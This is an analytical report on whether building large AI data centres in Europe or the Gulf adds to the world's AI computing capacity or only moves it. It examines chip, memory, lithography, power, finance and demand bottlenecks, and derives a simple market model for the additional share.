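# Does a large regional AI data-centre buildout speed up AI progress, or only move it?

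## The question and what is being compared

AI systems run on specialised chips in large data centres. Developers need these chips both to build a system and to run it for users. This capacity is called compute, and most of the world's compute is in the United States. Governments and advocates in other regions, notably Europe and the Gulf states, want more of it at home, mostly for regional reasons: tax revenue, security, and some guarantee that foreign firms will not cut off access to the best models. The most ambitious European proposals exceed 50 gigawatts of electrical power. Building on that scale might also matter to people elsewhere, because more compute in the world could mean that AI advances sooner.

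In August 2026, The Future Society, an AI-governance nonprofit, surveyed the case for a European buildout in *What compute on European soil might buy Europe*. It writes that a buildout might accelerate AI progress overall, "and with it the risks as much as the benefits". This depends partly on whether companies would have built the same capacity elsewhere anyway, and it notes that "views diverge" on that question.

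The sources disagree mainly about what is in short supply. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, argues that hosting more compute in Europe probably doesn't change the world total, because chipmakers already produce at close to maximum capacity, wherever the chips go. The think tank CNAS (2026) also calls chip production a binding constraint, meaning that the supply of chips limits the total and more of any other input adds nothing. The limit could instead be electricity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) describes grid congestion and waits of several years for a connection as a growing limit on new data centres. If finished chips have to wait for power, a region with spare power does add to the compute the world can run.

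### What an AI data centre holds, and how to measure it

An AI data centre has far more computing power per square metre than an ordinary data centre, which serves websites, streaming and office software. Xie and colleagues describe dense racks of servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar AI chips, with large amounts of memory to supply them with data and fast network links so that many chips can work on one job. The building needs liquid cooling, a structure reinforced to carry heavy racks, and a power supply that can sustain a heavy load around the clock. Power comes from the grid or, increasingly, from on-site gas turbines. The data centre can't operate without all of these parts, so a shortage of one can leave the money and equipment invested in the rest of the project idle.

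The chips are used to train new models, run experiments that test ideas for better models, and run finished models for users, which is called inference. The experiments are mostly smaller runs that never become products. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took more than half, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs.

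Capacity can be measured in gigawatts or H100-equivalents. Gigawatts (GW) measure the electrical power that a site or a whole region can supply to its data centres. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would be enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. The unit is popular because grid planners need it anyway, and because it is sometimes the only figure a company discloses. But a gigawatt can power more computing every year, so Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's on-paper speed with that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's on-paper speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

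OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its power capacity. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, its power capacity rose from 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW, a bit over ninefold, while its computing power rose about seventeenfold on Epoch's estimate. Dividing computing power by power capacity gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the start and about 900,000 at the end. So 10 GW that opens in 2030 will provide more computing power than 10 GW today, and a forecast in gigawatts understates the growth in computing.

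### Who has the compute now

The newest regional figures come from customs records, which are useful because almost all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, including Europe and the Gulf. The American lead is widening. The United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same release. Some delivered chips may not be running yet, since installation can take a while.

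For Europe, both The Future Society and Europe 2031 give about 5%. Europe 2031 adds that analysts put it at 6 to 7% in early 2025.

Estimates of China's share vary with the source and the unit of measurement. The Future Society puts it at 15%, which matches Epoch AI's count of GPU clusters as of May 2025. Europe 2031 puts it at 11.5% in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. On those two percentages, a gigawatt in China provides about 40% as much computing power as an average gigawatt elsewhere. The customs data show a similar gap, with China holding about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of the computing power. 何 reports that this is because China relies on weaker chips and has to work around export controls.

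The two estimates still differ, at 5% and 10%, though they should measure nearly the same quantity. The customs-based figure is the newer one. Smuggling probably makes any estimate unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median would be about a third of all the compute China has. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, to within an order of magnitude, and includes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Little of this matters for comparing Europe with the United States, because both use the same hardware and can be compared well enough in gigawatts.

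Estimates of the world total also differ. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the chips in Epoch's sales database need over 10 GW. Europe 2031 puts AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of the same year. Xie and colleagues could identify 13.8 GW for 2024 from public evidence on individual sites, 67% of it in the United States. The first figure is the power that a known stock of chips requires, while the other two are data-centre capacity, so a percentage from one count can't reliably be applied to a total from another.

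Estimates of future capacity differ far more. Xie and colleagues find 48.5 GW by 2030, based on plans that companies have disclosed. Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW by 2031, based on growth rates and chip supply. An analyst can't determine what would have opened elsewhere from announced projects alone, because most of the capacity in a forecast like Europe 2031's has not been announced yet.

### Additional and displaced capacity

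The Future Society defines a European buildout as an increase in Europe's share of the world's AI compute. That definition is sensible for a survey of what Europe might gain, but a larger share doesn't show whether the buildout adds to the world's total. Europe's share rises if Europe adds capacity that nobody else would have built, and also if it hosts chips that would otherwise have gone to Texas.

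A region's share of world AI capacity can also stay flat while its own capacity grows quickly. On the default path in Europe 2031, European AI capacity grows from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, yet Europe still has only slightly more than 5% of the world total. Those 21 GW are expected without any new policy, so they should not be credited to a buildout. Its effect should be measured by comparing 2031 with the extra effort to the counterfactual, which is 2031 without it.

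The rest of the analysis depends on two terms, additionality and displacement. Additionality is the share of a region's new capacity that the world would not otherwise have had by the same date. Displacement is the remaining share, which companies would have opened elsewhere. If a region opens 10 GW of new AI data centres, and companies would otherwise have opened 7 GW of that capacity elsewhere by the same date, the world gains 3 GW. Additionality is then 30% and displacement is 70%. Additionality is calculated by subtracting the world's total capacity without the buildout from the total with it, then dividing by the capacity the region built. This doesn't require knowing where the displaced capacity would have been.

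How much of a buildout counts as additional depends on the date chosen for the comparison. If a region opens 10 GW at the start of 2029, and the same 10 GW would otherwise have opened elsewhere at the start of 2030, then all of it is additional in mid-2029 and none of it is in mid-2030. Both measurements are correct, but neither alone shows that the world got the capacity a year earlier.

Gigawatt-years handle this better. One gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity available for one year, so the head start is worth 10 GW × 1 year = 10 gigawatt-years. Most real cases would probably mix the two effects. If 7 GW of the region's 10 would have opened elsewhere a year later, and the other 3 GW not at all, then over the first five years the world gains

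(7 GW × 1 year) + (3 GW × 5 years) = 22 gigawatt-years,

out of the 50 that the region's data centres supply. An analyst who ignored the head start would report 15.

Head starts are plausible because chips and sites do not become ready at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that chips may take additional time to come online after delivery. A region with a short time to power (the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its chips) could cut that wait, even if it did nothing to raise chip production. Europe 2031 allows for this in a footnote to its claim about the world total, but adds that some companies might prefer Europe for political reasons even where power takes longer to arrive. Moving there would then delay the use of their chips. If a company moves 10 GW to sites that open six months later than the ones it gave up, the world loses 5 gigawatt-years.

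A gigawatt-year also counts for more in earlier years, when the world has much less capacity. An extra 3 GW would be 10% of the 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026, but less than 1% of its total for 2031. Computing power is growing even faster. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A proposal whose sites mostly open in 2030 or 2031 therefore has to be judged against the world's capacity in those years.

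### From capacity to progress

Extra capacity is only the start of an estimate of AI progress. The whole chain is

change in progress = new capacity × additional share × part that serves AI development × response of progress to compute.

In the running example, 10 GW of new capacity with an additional share of 30% adds 3 GW to the world's total. If half of that serves AI development (training and experiments), developers have 1.5 GW more. The last factor converts those 1.5 GW into a time shift, which is how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives.

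Because the factors multiply, the result is zero if any one of them is zero. Europe 2031's account of the chip supply implies an additional share of about zero, so a reader who accepts it doesn't need to ask how progress responds to compute. Uncertainty also multiplies. If the additional share could be anything from 10% to 60%, the answer already has a sixfold range before the uncertainty in the later factors is included.

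By a rough estimate, less than a fifth of the world's AI compute went into developing frontier models (the most capable at a given time). Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers it tracks, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so those five had the use of a bit over a third. The one-fifth estimate assumes that the other four divided their compute between development and other uses as OpenAI did. The share may not stay this low, since Epoch AI expects that the top labs may have a much larger part of global compute within a few years.

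Even though only a fifth of compute goes to development, new capacity increases development compute by the same percentage as total compute if its owners use it in the same proportions as everyone else. For example, adding 3 GW to a world total of 30 GW would raise both by 10%. The one-fifth share affects the percentage increase only if the new capacity is split differently between uses than the old.

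The effect on AI progress may well depend on what a data centre is used for. The Future Society points out that firms, or the governments that license them, may refuse to place the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) in European data centres that fall below a certain security standard. Those data centres would serve other customers. But a lab that moves inference for its European users to Europe frees chips in America for training, so an inference-only site abroad can still speed up development at home. The size of this effect depends on how easily the company can shift work between sites, which is hard to judge from whether the new site is labelled for training or inference.

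How much more compute speeds up progress is a separate question. Ten percent more development compute need not make progress ten percent faster, because AI also improves through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Those methods come partly from experiments, which also need chips.

This chain separates three questions that much of the argument about regional buildouts combines: whether the region gains, whether the world's total compute grows, and whether AI advances sooner. A region can gain a great deal even if all of its new capacity would otherwise have been built elsewhere. Most of the benefits The Future Society lists for Europe, from tax revenue to bargaining power over access to frontier models, depend on where the compute is and who wants to use it. Europe would still get those benefits if none of the capacity added to the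 world's total, so evidence of them is not evidence that the world has more compute.

The world's total computing capacity can grow with little effect on AI progress if the new capacity goes to small cloud providers running last-generation models and frees no capacity at the frontier labs. AI progress could also speed up without any growth in the total, if a buildout moved chips to a lab that trains frontier models from a buyer who would have used them for ordinary cloud services.

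Location alone cannot distinguish these cases. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Norway could train an American company's next model or answer questions for a Norwegian bank.

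## What limits the world's AI computing capacity: chips, power, money or demand

An AI data centre needs chips, a building with electricity, investors to pay for both, and customers who will eventually pay the investors back. The capacity that the world actually runs depends on whichever of these is scarcest. Suppose that next year chipmakers deliver enough chips for 30 GW, developers finish powered buildings for 26 GW, investors are willing to fund 35 GW, and customers would pay for 40 GW. Then the world gains 26 GW, and chips for another 4 GW sit in storage. As a formula,

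new running capacity = the smallest of (chips, powered sites, finance, paying demand).

If a region then opens 5 GW of powered buildings that nobody had planned, the idle chips go there and the world's gain rises from 26 GW to 30 GW. The idle chips fill only 4 GW of the 5 GW, so additionality is 80%. If a neighbouring region opens another 5 GW a month later, the world gains nothing more, because every chip installed there has to come from another site.

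So a region adds to the total only if it supplies what is scarce, and only until something else becomes scarce.

The formula is too rigid because it leaves out how people respond when shortages raise prices. A developer who can't get a grid connection can buy gas engines, and an AI company that can't get memory can outbid a phone maker. How much these responses help depends on the time available, since outbidding a phone maker takes a quarter or two but building a chip factory takes years. Any claim about what limits capacity therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

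### Chips and memory

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but leave most of the manufacturing to others. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones by printing circuits onto silicon wafers. For the finest layers, it uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Memory makers produce DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers, and stack it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and its HBM on a shared base. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

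The main limit on AI computing capacity has changed several times in a few years. Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed these changes in a March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026). According to 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, which summarises the interview, the limit was packaging in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and memory and logic wafers (the wafers that carry processors) from 2026. Patel expects extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to become the limit between 2028 and 2030. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* likewise describes the industry as "now firmly in the silicon shortage phase".

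SemiAnalysis singles out N3, TSMC's family of 3-nanometre processes, as one of the biggest constraints. When N3 chips first went on sale in 2023, most of the demand came from phones and PCs. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC announced on 15 January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on new capacity during the year, and that customers were still asking for more. 2ooks reports that Nvidia has secured more than 70% of N3 capacity by 2027 because it committed earlier than Google and Amazon did. A new regional buyer with money and a powered site is therefore mostly buying chips made from wafers that Nvidia has already reserved, which leaves Nvidia with fewer chips for other customers.

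The supply of chips can grow fast and still fall short of what buyers would take at current prices. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the combined computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*.

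Memory may be the harder problem. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a post in upcurious's personal newsletter, estimates that one gigawatt of capacity built on Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, requires roughly 170,000 DRAM wafers and 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic. At that rate, a 10 GW buildout would need 1.7 million DRAM wafers and 550,000 logic wafers, and a region that contributes only land and electricity would supply none of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes that could have gone to other electronics. That ratio is heading towards four with the next version of HBM.

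But the same newsletter forecasts that AI will use only 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026, with the rest going into phones, PCs and everything else. This weakens the argument that the chip supply is fixed. If a new region's demand raises the price of memory, some memory will move from phones to AI servers, and the world's AI capacity will grow without any new factories. This is already happening to some extent. upcurious reports that DRAM contract prices have risen 40 to 70%, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview Patel described memory costs pushing consumers out of the market for phones and PCs. Additionality depends on how much more memory would move because of one region's orders, when the existing AI companies are already bidding for all they can get.

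New factories take longer. Memory makers have run out of finished factory space for new tools, according to upcurious, and one plant under way will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028. Packaging seems easier to expand, since it stopped being the tightest bottleneck within a year or two of the 2023 shortage. Orders from a region that announces a buildout in late 2026 can't bring a new memory plant into operation much before 2029.

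### The lithography arithmetic

Europe 2031 checks its forecast of 373 GW of AI compute against the number of EUV machines. It assumes around 700 machines by 2031 and calculates that they could in theory make enough chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of their output went into AI chips, that would be 390 to 430 GW, enough to meet the forecast.

The range is easy to reproduce from Patel's figures. It takes about 3.5 machines, running for a year, to make the chips for 1 GW. Seven hundred machines can then support 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year. This is a rate of production and should not be compared with a forecast of total capacity, although some summaries of the interview give it simply as a maximum of 200 GW. To get a total, one has to add up the years. ASML makes about 70 machines a year now and should reach about 100 by 2030, according to 2ooks. At an average of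 90 a year, a fleet of 700 in 2031 implies about 250 in 2026, or 475 on average over the six years:

475 machines × 6 years ÷ 3.5 machine-years per GW ≈ 814 GW,

which is in the middle of the range.

The forecast 373 GW includes about 30 GW already running at the start of 2026, so EUV machines only have to supply the other 343 GW, which is 39 to 44% of everything they could make. If operators also replace the old 30 GW as it ages, the share rises to 43 to 48%. The forecast can be easily met if AI gets all of the world's EUV output, but is only just feasible if AI gets half.

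Europe 2031 assumes for illustration that half of EUV output goes to AI, and doesn't argue that it will. Every extra ten percentage points that went to AI would allow another 78 to 87 GW of AI compute over the period, about four times the capacity the paper expects Europe to have in 2031. The share of output that goes to phones, PCs and ordinary servers may therefore affect the world total more than anything a European government does about data centres.

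Europe 2031 also expects growth to slow, from 3.4x a year historically to about 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines. At 2.2x, 30 GW of capacity grows by 36 GW in a year. At 1.25x, capacity grows by 75 GW, from 298 GW to 373 GW. The industry is therefore still expected to add about twice as much capacity in 2031 as in 2026. But half the output of 700 EUV machines is enough for 100 GW a year, which is more than the 75 GW forecast. On these assumptions, EUV alone can't explain the slowdown. There would also have to be memory and packaging shortages, which Europe 2031 mentions, or AI would have to get a smaller share of the machines' output.

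The 2.2x figure may be too high even for 2026. Rosa Del Mar (2026), another summary of the Patel interview, gives about 20 GW of new data-centre capacity in the United States this year. If that is 78% of the world's new capacity, matching the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026, the world adds about 26 GW and its capacity grows 1.9x. This is only a rough check, because a country's share of new compute isn't quite the same as its share of new data-centre capacity.

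These growth factors are in gigawatts. Computing capacity grows faster, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Growth of 2.2x in gigawatts therefore means about 3.1x in computing capacity, which is consistent with Josh You's estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, growth of 1.25x in gigawatts at the end of the forecast would still mean 1.75x in computing capacity.

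In the chip sales data, new computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, well down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is slowing further, but it is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown might be a lull before Rubin chips appear in Nvidia's sales.

The lithography estimate in Europe 2031, the sequence of shortages and the diagnosis of a silicon shortage all come from Patel or his firm, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He may well be right, and his business depends on knowing these supply chains in detail. But an error in the estimate of 3.5 machines per gigawatt would affect everything in this subsection.

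### Electricity and sites

The case for power as the limit was strongest in 2025. In March, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* described electricity supply as the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported that researchers at Epoch AI thought companies would probably get the chips and capital they needed but might run short of power by 2030. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to power.

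By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't know how many of them were running, so it considers two possible delays between sale and use. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. Sales grow so fast that even a three-month delay leaves about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold idle. Removing that delay would raise the world's running AI compute by about 25%, from 16 to 20 million H100-equivalents.

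That is a generous upper limit on what faster sites could have added at the time, because part of the delay is ordinary installation and testing, and some chip sellers book the revenue before the cloud company receives the hardware. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". So at least one large operator was getting its chips running faster while Microsoft was short of buildings.

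Powered sites can run short because grid connections are slow. A developer can commission a large data centre in one to two years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build, according to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that more than 20% of the world's planned data-centre capacity is at risk of a delayed connection. Waits are five to seven years in Northern Virginia, which hosts about 13% of the world's operating data-centre capacity, and reportedly exceed a decade in the United Kingdom.

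Other regions look better, although the evidence for them is less direct. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each region's projected data-centre electricity demand in 2030 by its projected generation capacity, and treats a ratio above 0.25 as high stress. The ratio is close to 0.5 in Ireland, between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia, and below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia. A low ratio doesn't guarantee a quick connection, since a region can have plenty of generation but slow permitting. Time to power also varies within Europe, which includes Ireland and Britain's grid-connection queue, but also the Nordic countries and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that already have large grid connections.

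Qu and colleagues make the strongest argument that a buildout in the right region would add to the world's computing capacity rather than only move it. They project that 10 to 15% of the world's data centres will still lack a power connection in 2030 if developers build where they now plan to. Their model moves those data centres to regions with spare energy and sends the computing work there over fibre-optic cables. More than 95% of the delayed capacity could then come online in 2030, mostly in Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, and at a lower construction cost. If these figures are right, the world would have roughly a tenth more running capacity in 2030.

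However, the model's constraints are energy, water, land, fibre connections and financing risk, but not chip supply. Qu and colleagues take future data-centre capacity from the International Energy Agency's scenarios and ask where the world could connect it. The study does not establish whether anyone would have the chips to fill the extra buildings. If there are only enough chips for the 85 to 90% of capacity that connects anyway, relocating the rest adds empty buildings. The study also covers data centres of every kind, many of which will hold no AI chips.

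There is also a good argument that power is less of a problem than the queues suggest, because developers can bypass the grid. Rosa Del Mar lists the options from the Patel interview: turbines derived from aircraft engines, piston engines, ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. Many companies can make these, whereas almost every advanced AI chip depends on TSMC and ASML. On-site power costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that a Blackwell chip, from the Nvidia generation before Rubin, rented for $4.08 an hour in April 2026. If the chip draws 2 kW, including its share of cooling and networking, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 20 cents an hour, or about 5% of the rent. A company that paid double for electricity would still make more money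 by running the chip than by leaving it unused.

By December 2025, Epoch AI's researchers had reached a similar view. They published an article in the institute's *AI energy use* series arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, a noticeable change from the institute's earlier warning about 2030.

Generating power on site also involves delays. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* describes a backlog of several years for gas turbines and quotes US Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that utilities "can't get enough power" to connect data centres fast enough. Data centres also need skilled workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* expects that higher salaries can draw enough of them into data-centre work for at least a few years. Even the best-funded projects take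 time to come online. In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI.

Power in 2026 looks like a serious limit locally and a weaker one globally. It determines which sites get chips first and adds to their cost. It could also reduce the number of chips running worldwide, depending on how long delivered chips wait for power. The best evidence on this, from late 2025, is mixed.

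### Money

Epoch AI estimates that companies will spend at an annual rate approaching $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026. That would be almost 1% of the world's economic output. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest clouds. Their capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and has lately grown about 70% a year.

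Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have so far been able to pay for their capital spending from their own earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. They could do this for some time, because they are among the most creditworthy firms in the world. But their managers would no longer decide alone how much to spend, and lenders may be less enthusiastic about AI than those managers are.

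Capital spending is also a poor guide to the capacity that opens in the same year. According to Rosa Del Mar, much of it goes to power agreements, turbine deposits and early construction for later years. A financing problem in 2027 would therefore mostly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029. Some projects would go ahead anyway, because their owners would already have paid for the parts that take longest.

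Money becomes a tighter limit as the largest AI developers take up more of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. For now they can grow faster than the total by renting compute that others would have used. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so they reach about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they can keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's compute does too, which would require capital spending to more than double each year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

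A shortage of money would slow the growth of the world's AI computing capacity but wouldn't stop it. Even if spending stayed flat, factories would keep making chips, and each year's chips would provide more computing per dollar than the last. A government or sovereign fund with its own capital, as in the Gulf, adds more to world capacity when money is scarce than when wafers are.

### Demand

Customers currently want more compute than they can get. GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, and Tunguz reports a 48% rise in sixty days for Blackwell chips. By June, the investment firm Apollo (2026) described on-demand GPU capacity as effectively sold out. Some of these sources invest in AI or sell research to those who do, so they have an interest in reporting strong demand.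 But the H100 went on sale in 2022, and old chips normally get cheaper to rent when better ones arrive, so the increase in its price is hard to explain without a shortage.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the supply of AI computing and the demand for it in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla calculate that the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce about 6 billion output tokens per second if they all ran one large open model, Kimi K2.6, on requests of the length that coding agents typically use. They model the time needed for computation and for moving data in and out of memory, and calibrate the result on 111 test runs on real hardware. They also estimate that demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second if every software developer who uses AI daily used it as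 heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do.

In the short run there was enough capacity, at least for requests of ordinary length, but demand appears to be growing faster than supply. Supply for a fixed model grows about 3.4x a year, while the available proxies for demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, grow about 10x. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9x a year, and demand catches up within five months under the high estimate of initial demand or in about three years under the low one.

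Other uncertainties widen that range further. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and if most of the growth comes from small models that need little computing, the 10x figure overstates the demand for chips. For some kinds of work, supply has also grown faster than the May estimate implied. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (November 2026), capacity for agentic inference (long tasks that a model carries out in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x. But 4.6x is less than half of 10x, and Epoch AI still described demand as greater than supply that month. Customers face rationing as a result, such as Anthropic's reduced quotas at peak hours.

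Demand could limit computing capacity in the future, because investors have paid for the buildout in expectation of revenue that mostly doesn't exist yet. According to estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast, capital spending on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $100 billion a year in 2025, while their combined revenue was on track for $20 billion. That five-to-one ratio can't last. If revenue doesn't catch up, investors will lose patience and the orders will stop.

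Revenue has been catching up, at least at Anthropic. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. These figures aren't comparable with the five-to-one ratio, because Anthropic rents its compute and doesn't pay the full construction cost up front, but they are some evidence that the demand is real. A stronger concern is that a few products, mainly coding tools, account for much of the growth, and that customers may cut back or move to cheaper models once they compare the bills with the results.

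If that happened, the shortage could end quickly, because customers can cancel chip orders within a week, while new factories take more than a year to build. The price of renting a chip would fall, and hyperscalers would postpone the sites they had not started. TSMC and the memory makers have seen gluts before and would delay their own expansion, which would hold down the chip supply for years after demand recovered.

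### How to tell which limit binds

An analyst can usually work out which input is scarce in a given year from a few observable signs.

| Sign | Chips scarce | Powered sites scarce | Money scarce | Demand scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips that aren't running | Few | Many | Few | More over time |
| Powered buildings without chips | Many | Few | Some | Many |
| Chip rental prices | High | High | High | Falling |
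| Longest lead times | Wafers, memory | Grid connections, turbines | None stand out | None stand out |
| Cancelled projects | Few | Those without a connection | Many, despite waiting customers | Many |

Rental prices are the easiest of these indicators to follow, and analysts often rely on them too heavily. High prices rule out a lack of demand, but they can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of power, because customers pay more for a running chip in either case. Idle chips suggest that power is short, while idle buildings suggest that chips are. Lead times also help, but some inputs always have long ones. A five-year queue for power in Virginia doesn't mean the world is short of powered sites if developers can find them in Texas.

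The evidence suggests that chips will be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, especially memory and N3 wafers. Rental prices are high even for old hardware, DRAM prices have risen steeply, and Nvidia has reserved most of TSMC's N3 output. CoreWeave's short installation times are also consistent with chips being the scarce part. This conclusion is uncertain because Apollo sees shortages at many layers of the supply chain at once, which is unusual, and when several limits are close together, a small change can make a different one the main limit. A region that already has power available could still get some chips running a few months earlier, but a site that starts now will mostly miss this period.

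The limit from 2028 to 2031 is much harder to predict, though chips are still the most likely one. New memory plants should start to help from late 2028, and if Patel is right, EUV machines will then become the limit. Bank of America also expects demand to exceed supply through 2029, according to Tunguz. But power, money and demand are each more plausible limits in this period than they are today. Power could become the limit again because, on Europe 2031's forecast, the world would have to connect around 75 GW a year by 2031, about twice as much as in 2026, and the transmission lines may take eight years. Money is a more plausible limit because the hyperscalers will have spent several years investing more than they earn.

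Funding and demand for AI computing would probably fall together, since investors stop paying when they no longer expect customers. A publicly funded buildout would add the most to the world's computing capacity in that case, because its backers could buy chips that nobody else wanted while TSMC had spare capacity. But they would also be opening data centres when investors thought there were already too many.

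## How to estimate the share of new capacity that is additional

Higher prices lead suppliers to provide some extra chips and sites, so the share of new capacity that is additional is usually between 0 and 100%. A small market model helps to estimate it.

### A market for chips, sites and computing

Every running gigawatt needs a gigawatt's worth of chips and a gigawatt of powered sites. Neither can replace the other, so the two must grow together. In a settled market, the price users pay for running capacity equals the cost of the chips plus the cost of the site. All three can be in the same unit, such as cents per chip-hour.

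Three numbers describe how this market responds to small changes:

- s is the price rise needed to get one more gigawatt of sites elsewhere.
- c is the price rise needed to get chips for one more gigawatt.
- d is the price fall needed for users to take one more gigawatt.

A large s means sites are hard to add, and a large c means chips are hard to add. A large d means users want little more computing at prices close to the current one.

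Suppose a region opens R gigawatts of powered sites, regardless of price, and adds no other inputs. Sites become cheaper, so developers elsewhere drop some of their most expensive projects. Running capacity also becomes cheaper, so users want more of it. But more capacity requires more chips, which raises chip prices and offsets part of the saving.

Call the world's gain x. Sites elsewhere shrink by R − x, which lowers the price of sites by s(R − x). Chip output grows by x, which raises the price of chips by cx. Users will take x more only if their price falls by dx. The market settles when these changes balance:

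s(R − x) − cx = dx, so **x/R = s/(s + c + d)**.

With s = 3, c = 5 and d = 2, a region that opens 10 GW of sites adds 3 GW to the world's total. Developers elsewhere open 7 GW less, so sites become 21 cents cheaper (7 × 3). The extra 3 GW makes chips 15 cents more expensive (3 × 5). Users therefore pay 6 cents less, which is just enough for them to take the extra 3 GW (3 × 2).

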